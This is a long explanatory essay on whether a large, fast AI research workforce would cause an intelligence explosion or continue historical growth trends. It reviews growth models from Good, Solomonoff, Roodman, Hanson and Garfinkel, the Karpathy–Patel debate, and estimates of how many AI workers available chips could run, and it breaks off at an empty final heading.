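# Would a fast, parallel AI workforce cause an intelligence explosion or continue existing growth trends?

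## What is being claimed, and what would count as an explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement to the systems also improves the workforce that will make the next improvement. Training one human researcher takes decades, whereas a company with one AI system that can do the job can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and faster computers make every copy work faster. Some people expect such a workforce to make technology and the economy depart from their past trends. Others think that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years and that AI would continue that acceleration, and still others expect growth to continue at about its present rate.

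The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's conclusion depends on how much better each new machine would be and how soon it would arrive, but his argument gives no numbers for either. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10%, the next by 1%, the next by 0.1%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain levels off at about 11%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and makes the general objection that an explosion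 may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop has to wait for some input that AI cannot supply.

### Putting numbers on the loop

The best-known figures for an intelligence explosion come from *Staring into the Singularity*, a 1996 essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Laurel Papworth. The essay assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by researchers. If AIs that think as fast as human researchers took over the work, they would double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they could then do the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so computing speed would become infinite four years after the AIs started. The tenth doubling would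 take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes.

A fuller model is older. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and asked what would happen when artificial computer scientists joined the human ones. Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

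dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, the community grows as fast as money can buy computers for it, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which makes a community of constant size 1 double x every four years. A community of size 2 would do it in two. Putting the equations together gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

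and the important part is the square. When c is large, doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff put that date at 4.62 years for R = 1, at 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and at 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (R = 1 means that, at the starting price, one year of spending buys a machine community equal to the human one.) So a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the end by a factor of less than five. Money moves the date, but the loop produces the shape.

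Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He remarked that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the last 11 years of his main scenario. All of this depends on a few assumptions, and he and Yudkowsky both acknowledged some of them.

The biggest assumption in both models is constant difficulty, meaning that the same amount of research always produces the same percentage improvement. Solomonoff called the continued exponential fall in costs the critical part of his equations. He noted that it had held only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Yudkowsky (1998) conceded more in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: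 The Moore's Law Argument*. He called his series an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it, and accepted that nothing justified an endless run of equal doublings. He still regarded the series as pessimistic, because it counted only faster thinking and left out better thinking.

Both models also assume that twice as much research labour yields twice as much progress. Solomonoff suspected that his assumption was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full detail, so n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science. Economists who model research usually assume instead that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number yields less than twice the progress.

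Both also assume that only thinking limits the pace of progress. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* tests this assumption with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. Suppose that Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. How much would the next generation of chips slow down or speed up? The essay calls it "way off base" to expect the old computers to return progress to its 1998 pace. Computers are one input among several, and the engineers' brains run at the same speed either way. Yudkowsky and Solomonoff had in mind a case where the engineers run on the chips too. Even then, new chips have to be manufactured, and no factory can produce a new generation in two minutes.

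This is why the argument has moved from hardware to software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, while developers can put a better AI system to work on AI research almost as soon as they have it. The current claim is that better algorithms, data and training methods could drive the loop without new chips.

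### Kinds of growth

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how the shape of a growth curve depends on the way growth responds to size. The standard equation is

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

where A is whatever is growing and the exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, A grows by the same amount each year and traces a straight line. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth, and every doubling takes equally long. If p is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising. That is super-exponential growth, and with this equation it is always hyperbolic: each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, the doubling times add up to a finite sum, and the curve hits a vertical wall, a finite-time singularity. Yudkowsky's series is what comes out when p is 2, and Solomonoff's equation approaches the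 same case as c grows.

Hyperbolic growth can accelerate slowly for a long time. If p is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, the tenth still takes about 13 months, and the curve doesn't reach infinity until about 30 years after the start. Someone who saw only the first few doublings would have trouble telling the curve from an exponential.

Ord's own contribution is to show that growth can be super-exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If A increases at a rate proportional to A·log(A), which is only slightly stronger feedback than in the exponential case, it follows a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Its doubling times keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum is infinite. The table compares the cases, each with a first doubling of two years.

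| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Time for ten doublings | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| Super-exponential without a singularity (double exponential) | 2 years | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months | 3 months | 6.9 years | never |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 34 hours | just under 4 years | 4 years |

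The last column matters less than it seems to. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model predicts a singularity, some factor it leaves out must become decisive by that date, much as an exponential curve stops fitting a growing population when food runs low. Even if a hyperbola fits for only a few years, capability could rise enormously in that time.

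Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. At ten times today's pace, they estimate, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips.

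The same history can count as an explosion under one definition but not another. A burst that delivered ten years of progress in one year and then levelled off would be an explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues, and so would a sufficiently fast double exponential. Conversely, a hyperbolic curve whose first doubling takes 150 years goes to infinity after 300, so it meets Cunningham and colleagues' mathematical definition even though growth would stay slow for the lifetime of everyone now alive. Chan and colleagues' definition is better for the event because people could observe years of advances arriving in months, but not an infinity. The term "finite-time singularity" already covers that feature of a curve.

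### Capability, speed and output

When people on all sides of this debate discuss growth, they switch between the level of AI capability, how fast that level rises, and the growth of economic output. Output is usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year.

Capability is what AI systems can do at a given moment, and the usual measures of it are recent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model, with more credit for success on harder ones. The evaluation group METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Cunningham and colleagues use both terms as shorthand for capability but warn that both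 measures have flaws.

Speed is the change in capability per year. The method behind the ECI, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is meant partly to detect sudden accelerations, such as those automated AI research might bring. But an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ in that the spacing of the scores comes from assumptions in the statistical model, so a ten-point gain at one level need not be as large as a ten-point gain at another. A straight line on the ECI therefore does not prove steady progress, because stretching the top of the scale would make the same models trace an accelerating curve.

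Many modellers therefore track efficiency, which does have a natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. But efficiency doesn't measure intelligence either. Ord observes that models built on it describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more workers of unchanged ability. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make the workers smarter.

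Economic output has the clearest unit but responds most slowly. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, it would double in about two years and eight months.

Each of these can change without the others. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion in AI progress very seriously, grant that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might quickly improve at the narrow skills that AI research rewards while their broader economic usefulness lags. Conversely, if AI systems stopped improving at about human level and companies ran billions of them, output might grow much faster.

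### The three views

According to the explosion view, an AI workforce would break the existing growth path. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the first AI systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed stock of computing power. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, call such an event "a qualitative shift" from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. They claim only that it could happen, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also answer the objection that technologies have always helped to build their successors without causing an explosion, as when better chips run better tools for designing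 chips. They argue that AI differs in how much of the work it does. A design tool helps an engineer, who remains the scarce input, while an AI researcher replaces the engineer on a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the process than the last one did.

The other two views both came up in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would greatly speed up AI progress and cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, "but it's business as usual", because he thinks humanity has been in an intelligence explosion for decades.

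Karpathy takes the steady-growth view. He looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and could not find it. Each spread so slowly, and alongside so many other changes, that GDP stayed on the same exponential. He expects the same pattern with AI, which he thinks will do some things well and fail at others, with firms adopting it gradually and growth continuing at 2%. He denies that replacing labour makes AI special, saying that computers also replaced labour without changing the growth rate.

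Patel defended the accelerating-trend view, with some of the explosion view mixed in. He argued that growth has been constant for only two or three centuries. Over human history it has risen from near zero to perhaps 0.02% a year after farming began, 0.2% on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and 2% since. At those last two rates, output doubles in about 350 years and 35 years. He expects another step of the same kind, to something like 20%, and doesn't think it requires a single godlike machine. In his account, a growing population meant more people to have ideas and carry them out for most of history, but population in the leading economies has now stagnated. Billions of AI workers at about human level, each starting companies and making products, would make it grow again.

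Patel's version depends more on the number of minds than on their speed, and history offers some support for this. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an older debate about the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity, one participant objected to the claim that progress speeds up because processors get faster. The participant wrote that progress had already accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years, even though the processors involved, human brains, had not become any faster.

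In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Karpathy expected both an accelerating intelligence explosion and GDP growth fixed at 2% "like it's some law of nature". The complaint is partly right. Karpathy agreed, when Patel asked, that AI is continuous with a "hyper-exponential" trend, and growth cannot be both hyper-exponential and constant at 2%. But someone who thinks the economy absorbs new technology slowly can consistently expect AI capability to soar while GDP growth stays the same. Karpathy's remark that the exponential will get "extremely vertical" is also compatible with constant growth, because any exponential eventually looks steep on an ordinary chart, even at 2%. Some of the disagreement is also about quantities. Karpathy guessed that pure knowledge work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy, while Mowshowitz, who also counted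 the knowledge tasks inside mixed jobs and gave them a higher value, estimated about 75%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* argued that the historical trend of hyper-exponential growth has a vertical asymptote, so anyone who expects AI to continue it is predicting an upheaval. The commenter thinks the trend lapsed only because the number of minds having ideas depends on human reproduction, and that it will resume when that dependence ends. The explosion view and the accelerating-trend view can therefore predict the same eventual outcome. Patel's 20% is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, but a growth rate that had risen from 2% to 20% would give no reason to expect the rise to stop there.

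The two views differ on what would cause growth to speed up and how the change would unfold. On the explosion view, the cause is a new feedback loop within AI research, which could run for months in a few data centres before it had much effect on the rest of the economy. On the accelerating-trend view, the cause is a loop thousands of years old, in which more people produce more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people. AI workers would restore the last link, which weakened when population growth slowed. Growth should then rise across the whole economy as AI workers spread through it.

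Karpathy replied that both presuppose a discrete jump, for which he can find no precedent in the statistics. Patel offered the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, when the growth rate rose tenfold with no single decisive invention behind it. Karpathy said he was a little suspicious of the records from before that time and would have to take a look.

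## Has economic growth been accelerating all along?

The records Karpathy said he would have to look at are estimates of population and economic output at various dates. Researchers have been fitting curves to these estimates since 1960. Most of the curves show growth speeding up over thousands of years, and most go to infinity at a date that is close or already past.

The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows the pattern without any curve-fitting: it lists how long the world economy took to double. On estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, the first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six, ending in 1975, took roughly 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. If growth had been exponential, every doubling would have taken the same time. But the doubling after 1975 took 20 years, and the latest has taken longer. So anyone who thinks AI would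 continue an old acceleration has to show that the acceleration was real and explain why it stopped.

### Curves through the long record

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took estimates of world population over 2,000 years and fitted the equation

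dY/dt = s·Y¹⁺ᴮ

where Y is the population and s is a constant. This is Ord's growth equation with 1 + B in place of p. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, s·Yᴮ, so B is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when Y rises by 1%. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the growth rate in year t depends only on B and on the time left until the infinity at date T:

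growth rate = 1 / (B·(T − t))

Von Foerster and his colleagues found that B was about 1. At that value, a population grows by 1% a year when doomsday is a century away and by 2% a year when it is fifty years away.

They also had a reason for expecting B to differ from 0. If two villages each grow by 1% a year and have no contact, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no interaction between people. Real people compete for resources, which slows growth in a crowded world, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) suspects that the three researchers chose the date informally in 1960 and then fitted the rest of the curve to it. As of early October 2026, the predicted doomsday is five weeks away. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968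 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a less technical account of the same research.

The economist Michael Kremer extended the population series to a million years in "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993). For dates before 10,000 BCE he used three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, and for later dates he relied mostly on a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He tested whether population grew faster in periods that started with more people, rather than fitting a curve to the population levels, and found that it did. His estimate of B was 1.03 in one regression and 1.22 in another that stopped at 1960. Kremer was estimating the strength of the feedback, not a date, but Garfinkel (2020) points out in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that his trend, continued without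 a pause, would have produced infinite growth rates early in the twenty-first century.

Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made two changes. He fitted world output instead of population, because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. And he put chance into the equation. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and the change then affects all later growth, which earlier fits had ignored. In his model, roughly,

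growth rate = s·Yᴮ + δ + a random shock

where δ stands for decay, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion. A computer can run the fitted model many times to produce alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, the economy took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE.

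In the preferred fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 2019, the model's estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output only a possibility. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

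That date moves only a little when Roodman changes the data on world output. Adding Deevey's ancient figures brings it forward to 2041, and using annual figures after 1950 as well pushes it back to 2060. Fitting population instead of output moves it to 2175, because population growth has slowed much more than output growth. Oddly, the million-year version implies a 98% chance that growth would never have taken off for the humans of a million years ago. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman is sure it leaves things out.

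A harder test is to fit the model only to data from before a given date and see whether it predicts what came next. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was more sudden than the smooth curve predicted. The figures since 1990 are all lower than predicted. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, the formula above gives growth of about 6.5% a year for the world economy in 2019, but the economy had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year.

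### Why growth might feed on itself

The explanation in Kremer's paper, which he adapted from the demographer Ronald Lee, mattered more than the curve. Let P be population, A the level of technology and Y output.

1. More people find more ideas. Everyone can use a discovery once somebody has made it, so what counts is the total number of discoverers. The growth rate of A is g·P, where g is a constant.
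2. Ideas raise output. Y = A·Pᵅ, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
3. Output feeds more people. Before industry, people who had more than they needed to survive raised more children, until income per head fell back to some subsistence level m. So Y/P = m.

The second and third steps together give P¹⁻ᵅ = A/m. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. In general the growth rate of P is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, and the first step says what the growth rate of A is. Therefore

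growth rate of P = g·P / (1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate, which is von Foerster's equation with B = 1. B is lower if inventors partly duplicate each other's work or if ideas get harder to find (represented by λ and β in the models of AI research), but growth stays super-exponential as long as B is above 0.

Roodman shows that the same thing happens in a modern economy with machines and schools, if people can invest output in every input. He starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three is like adding a second copy of the world economy, so it doubles output, and doubling technology doubles output again. With output now at 4, people have four times as much to invest, so each input triples from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold. In the next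 generation, output grows 49-fold.

Textbook models of growth avoid this result by leaving out some of the investment. In his model from the 1950s, Robert Solow assumed that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates, which determine how fast everything else grows. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. When he lets every input depend on output, growth either accelerates or dies away, and almost never settles at a constant positive rate.

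### Hanson's three modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at much the same record and saw three long periods of constant growth with transitions between them. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE. The table gives the growth modes from his preferred version of the fit.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Doublings of world output |
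|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The late date for industry follows from how the model combines the modes. Each transition has a setting for how abrupt it is. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and in the fitted model it took over abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other grow, and the fitted transition between them is so slow that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, was still in the middle of it in 2000.

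On this reading, each new mode is a small, fast-growing part of a slow-growing economy for a long time before it noticeably affects total output. Hanson tentatively suggests that science was that part for the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

He then asks what a fourth mode would look like. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Under hunting, it doubled about 150 times as fast as the size of the largest animal brains did before humans existed. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these ratios, the world economy would double every 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively. The timing is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next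 mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976, respectively. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

I would not put much weight on the weeks.

The forecast depends on three ratios, one of which compares economies with animal brains, and it has changed with the method. In an earlier post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) expects a doubling time "measured in days, not years" but adds that the evidence suggests this only weakly.

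The model fits past growth better than a single hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. But it should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Fitted to data up to 1900, Hanson's preferred version predicts 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but output in his series grew 37-fold. Since then it has overestimated growth. At its 2020 midpoint, the model has output doubling every 12 or 13 years, while the last doubling took 19.

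Some of the industrial jump also comes from how output was measured. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, multiplied output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four to account for goods that did not exist then. He in effect called this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and offered a second series without it. Roodman left the adjustment out, arguing that goods also improved in quality and variety before 1800.

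### How much of the ancient record is data?

Garfinkel checked the sources and concluded that they offer very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used before, and the better-founded ones were, if anything, in slight tension with a hyperbolic trend. When he used more recent data to estimate a main parameter in Kremer's model, the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

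The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the overlaps. Angus Maddison, the main source for historical output, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for his figures before 1500, and DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income figures. Roodman also uses McEvedy and Jones, and he fills gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per head falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think income in Europe rose.

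He also found an apparent error in one of the figures behind Hanson's hunting mode. The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss estimated that half a million people lived between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, but multiplying Weiss's area by his density gives 9.65 million, more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BCE. Figures this unreliable can't be used to measure how fast the hunting population grew.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration between the ten millennia before that date and the fifteen centuries after it. But he thought that people who discard the bad data should return to whatever they found plausible beforehand, and that gradual acceleration with a lot of noise is a simpler hypothesis than three exponentials and two jumps. He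 also said that the data after 1500, the only data Garfinkel trusts, fit three clean exponentials very poorly.

Roodman replies that Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), whereas any B above 0 gives super-exponential growth and a singularity. With a B of 0.55, growth would fail Garfinkel's test, but output would still go to infinity. Roodman grants that growth may have sped up in episodes, but notes that Hanson's episodes also lead to a singularity, since each new growth mode would arrive sooner and run faster than the last.

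This answers Hanson's version of the episodic view better than Garfinkel's. If there were only one or two transitions, with no rule connecting them, the record does not imply another. Roodman puts "significant weight" on the possibility that the episodes are all behind us. Growth did accelerate strongly between about 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century, despite the dispute over data. This shows, as Patel argued against Karpathy, that 2% growth is not a natural constant, but it does not show that a single law of acceleration has been at work since the Stone Age.

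### Where the loop broke

Growth at the technological frontier has long been steady. Roodman reports that US income per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of the rising rate that his model predicts. Slate Star Codex's "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy against the date and finds a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century, but the line breaks around 1960.

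Some evidence suggests that productivity growth has been slower than exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages across countries and periods. Those amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, the percentage growth rate falls between the steps, which fits Karpathy's view of the present better than Patel's. The steps look more like Hanson's or Garfinkel's account of history than like a smooth hyperbola.

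The usual explanation of the slowdown is that more output stopped producing more people, the third step in Kremer's loop, and so stopped producing more people to make discoveries. For most of history, more output meant more surviving children, but in the industrial era richer people began to have fewer. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

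In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson discusses the growth models he finds most plausible, in which each improvement in technology takes more research effort than the last. In these models, a population that grows at a steady percentage rate can sustain steady growth in output but not accelerating growth, which is consistent with growth not having risen since 1880. If output feeds back into population, the same models give super-exponential growth. They therefore cover both the acceleration before the fertility decline and the steady growth after it.

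If population growth sustains economic growth, as this explanation holds, income per head should grow more slowly when the population does. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept rising at about the same rate. Defenders can answer that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and that it can outgrow the population for a long time as more people go into research and more countries join in. This is reasonable, but it means that two centuries of steady growth were partly a coincidence, because the share of people doing research happened to rise enough to offset slower population growth.

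### AI workers as a new population

Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) applied this reasoning to AI. If AI systems can do the work of people, including research, higher output can again increase the number of minds, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI systems. Roodman likewise regards AI as the most plausible way for the historical acceleration to resume.

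Fitted growth curves can mislead about how fast the restored loop would run. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. But the date is that early partly because the model doesn't account for the slowdown, so it already predicts growth far above the present rate. If the loop instead restarted from the 3.7% a year of 2000 to 2019, with B at 0.55, growth would take about 43 years to reach 30%, and output would rise about 45-fold on the way. That would be the greatest economic change in history, but slow by the standards of the explosion view.

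An AI loop could be faster than the old one because copies don't have to grow up first, and because a company could assign most of its copies to research, whereas very few farmers invented anything. But these arguments are about AI, and the value of B that Roodman found in the historical record is not evidence for or against them.

An objection to using this long-run data is that growth before about 1800 seems to have little bearing on what a million copies of a program will do. Most people then lived near subsistence, so world output grew mostly because the population did. A curve fitted to those millennia describes how quickly farmers multiplied as crops, tools and the supply of land improved. Garfinkel doubts that innovation was even the main cause of premodern growth, though he describes his reading in the history of agriculture as shallow.

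Those who expect acceleration can reply that their argument doesn't depend on evidence from farming societies. They reason from how ideas and investment work that growth speeds up once output can buy every input, including labour. History supports this reasoning if growth accelerated while rising output led to population growth and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. In Roodman's equations, growth still tends to take off even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as US data since 1930 suggest.

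The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up most of what made the long record impressive, because a prediction from the equations is only as good as their assumptions. The assumption that output can buy every input is strong. Roodman relaxed it by adding natural resources that renew slowly and that economic activity uses up. The simulated economy still accelerated, and it took off about 1,000 years earlier than it had without them, because the resources had slowly built up. Then it exhausted them, and output fell almost to nothing.

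## How many AI workers could there be, and how fast?

The size of an AI workforce would depend on the supply of chips. Published estimates of how many AI workers one company's chips could run range from about 100,000 to about 300 million. Most come from dividing the amount of text the chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system writes to do a day of human work. Researchers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The count includes much more than the answers users see, because AI systems also reason and operate software by writing tokens.

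### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated OpenAI's chip count and daily output in October 2025, and Chan and colleagues give a figure for how much text represents a day of research. The following calculation combines these figures.

1. OpenAI had computing power worth about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 44% of it, or 480,000 chips, ran finished models, and the rest went to training and experiments.
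2. With GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, those 480,000 chips could write about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is about 460 tokens per second per chip.
3. In a test on AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If such a run counts as a researcher's working day, an hour of human work is worth about 62,500 tokens.
4. Dividing 19 trillion by 500,000 gives 38 million researchers, or about 80 per chip.

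Chan and colleagues round the daily output down to 10 trillion tokens and get 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, from 2 million to 200 million. In their main text they claim only that one developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Even this claim depends on AI systems reaching expert level in AI research and costing about as much to run as today's systems.

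Epoch AI checked the daily token output in two ways. First, 480,000 chips in realistic use perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day, and GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, which allows for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT handled roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% for software developers who buy access, the total is 20 trillion tokens. The two estimates roughly agree, but the second counts tokens that customers were already using, so OpenAI would have had to close ChatGPT to use all of them for research.

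The chip count is also a year old. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the computing power of leading AI companies has been growing three- to fourfold a year. Tripling the number of chips would raise the 38 million to more than 100 million, if newer models need no more computation per token.

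The third step is the weakest, because the half million tokens are what the models wrote during their runs, not what they would need to write to match a good researcher's day. Epoch AI gets 240,000 tokens a day from the speed of human thought, which it puts at about 380 words a minute. It also reports that GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which comes to between 800,000 and 8 million for an eight-hour day. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, assumes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month. That is 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million per working day.

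| Tokens for one day of human work | Where the figure comes from | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Low end of the range in Chan and colleagues | 380 million |
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 500,000 | Model runs on AI research tasks | 38 million |
| 2.9 million | Assumption by 01.me | 6.6 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

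The same chips running the same model could amount to 2.4 million or 380 million AI workers, depending on which of Epoch AI's two conversions you use. Epoch AI combined the two and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Other methods give lower totals. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses the market prices of tokens and chip rental to estimate that one H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, a chip running day and night does the work of six people, and 480,000 chips do the work of 2.9 million. An older method divides a company's computing power by that of the human brain. Epoch AI assumes the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and gets only about 100,000 workers. But this method assumes that an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job, and nobody knows precisely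 how much computation the brain does.

### Forecasts and running agents

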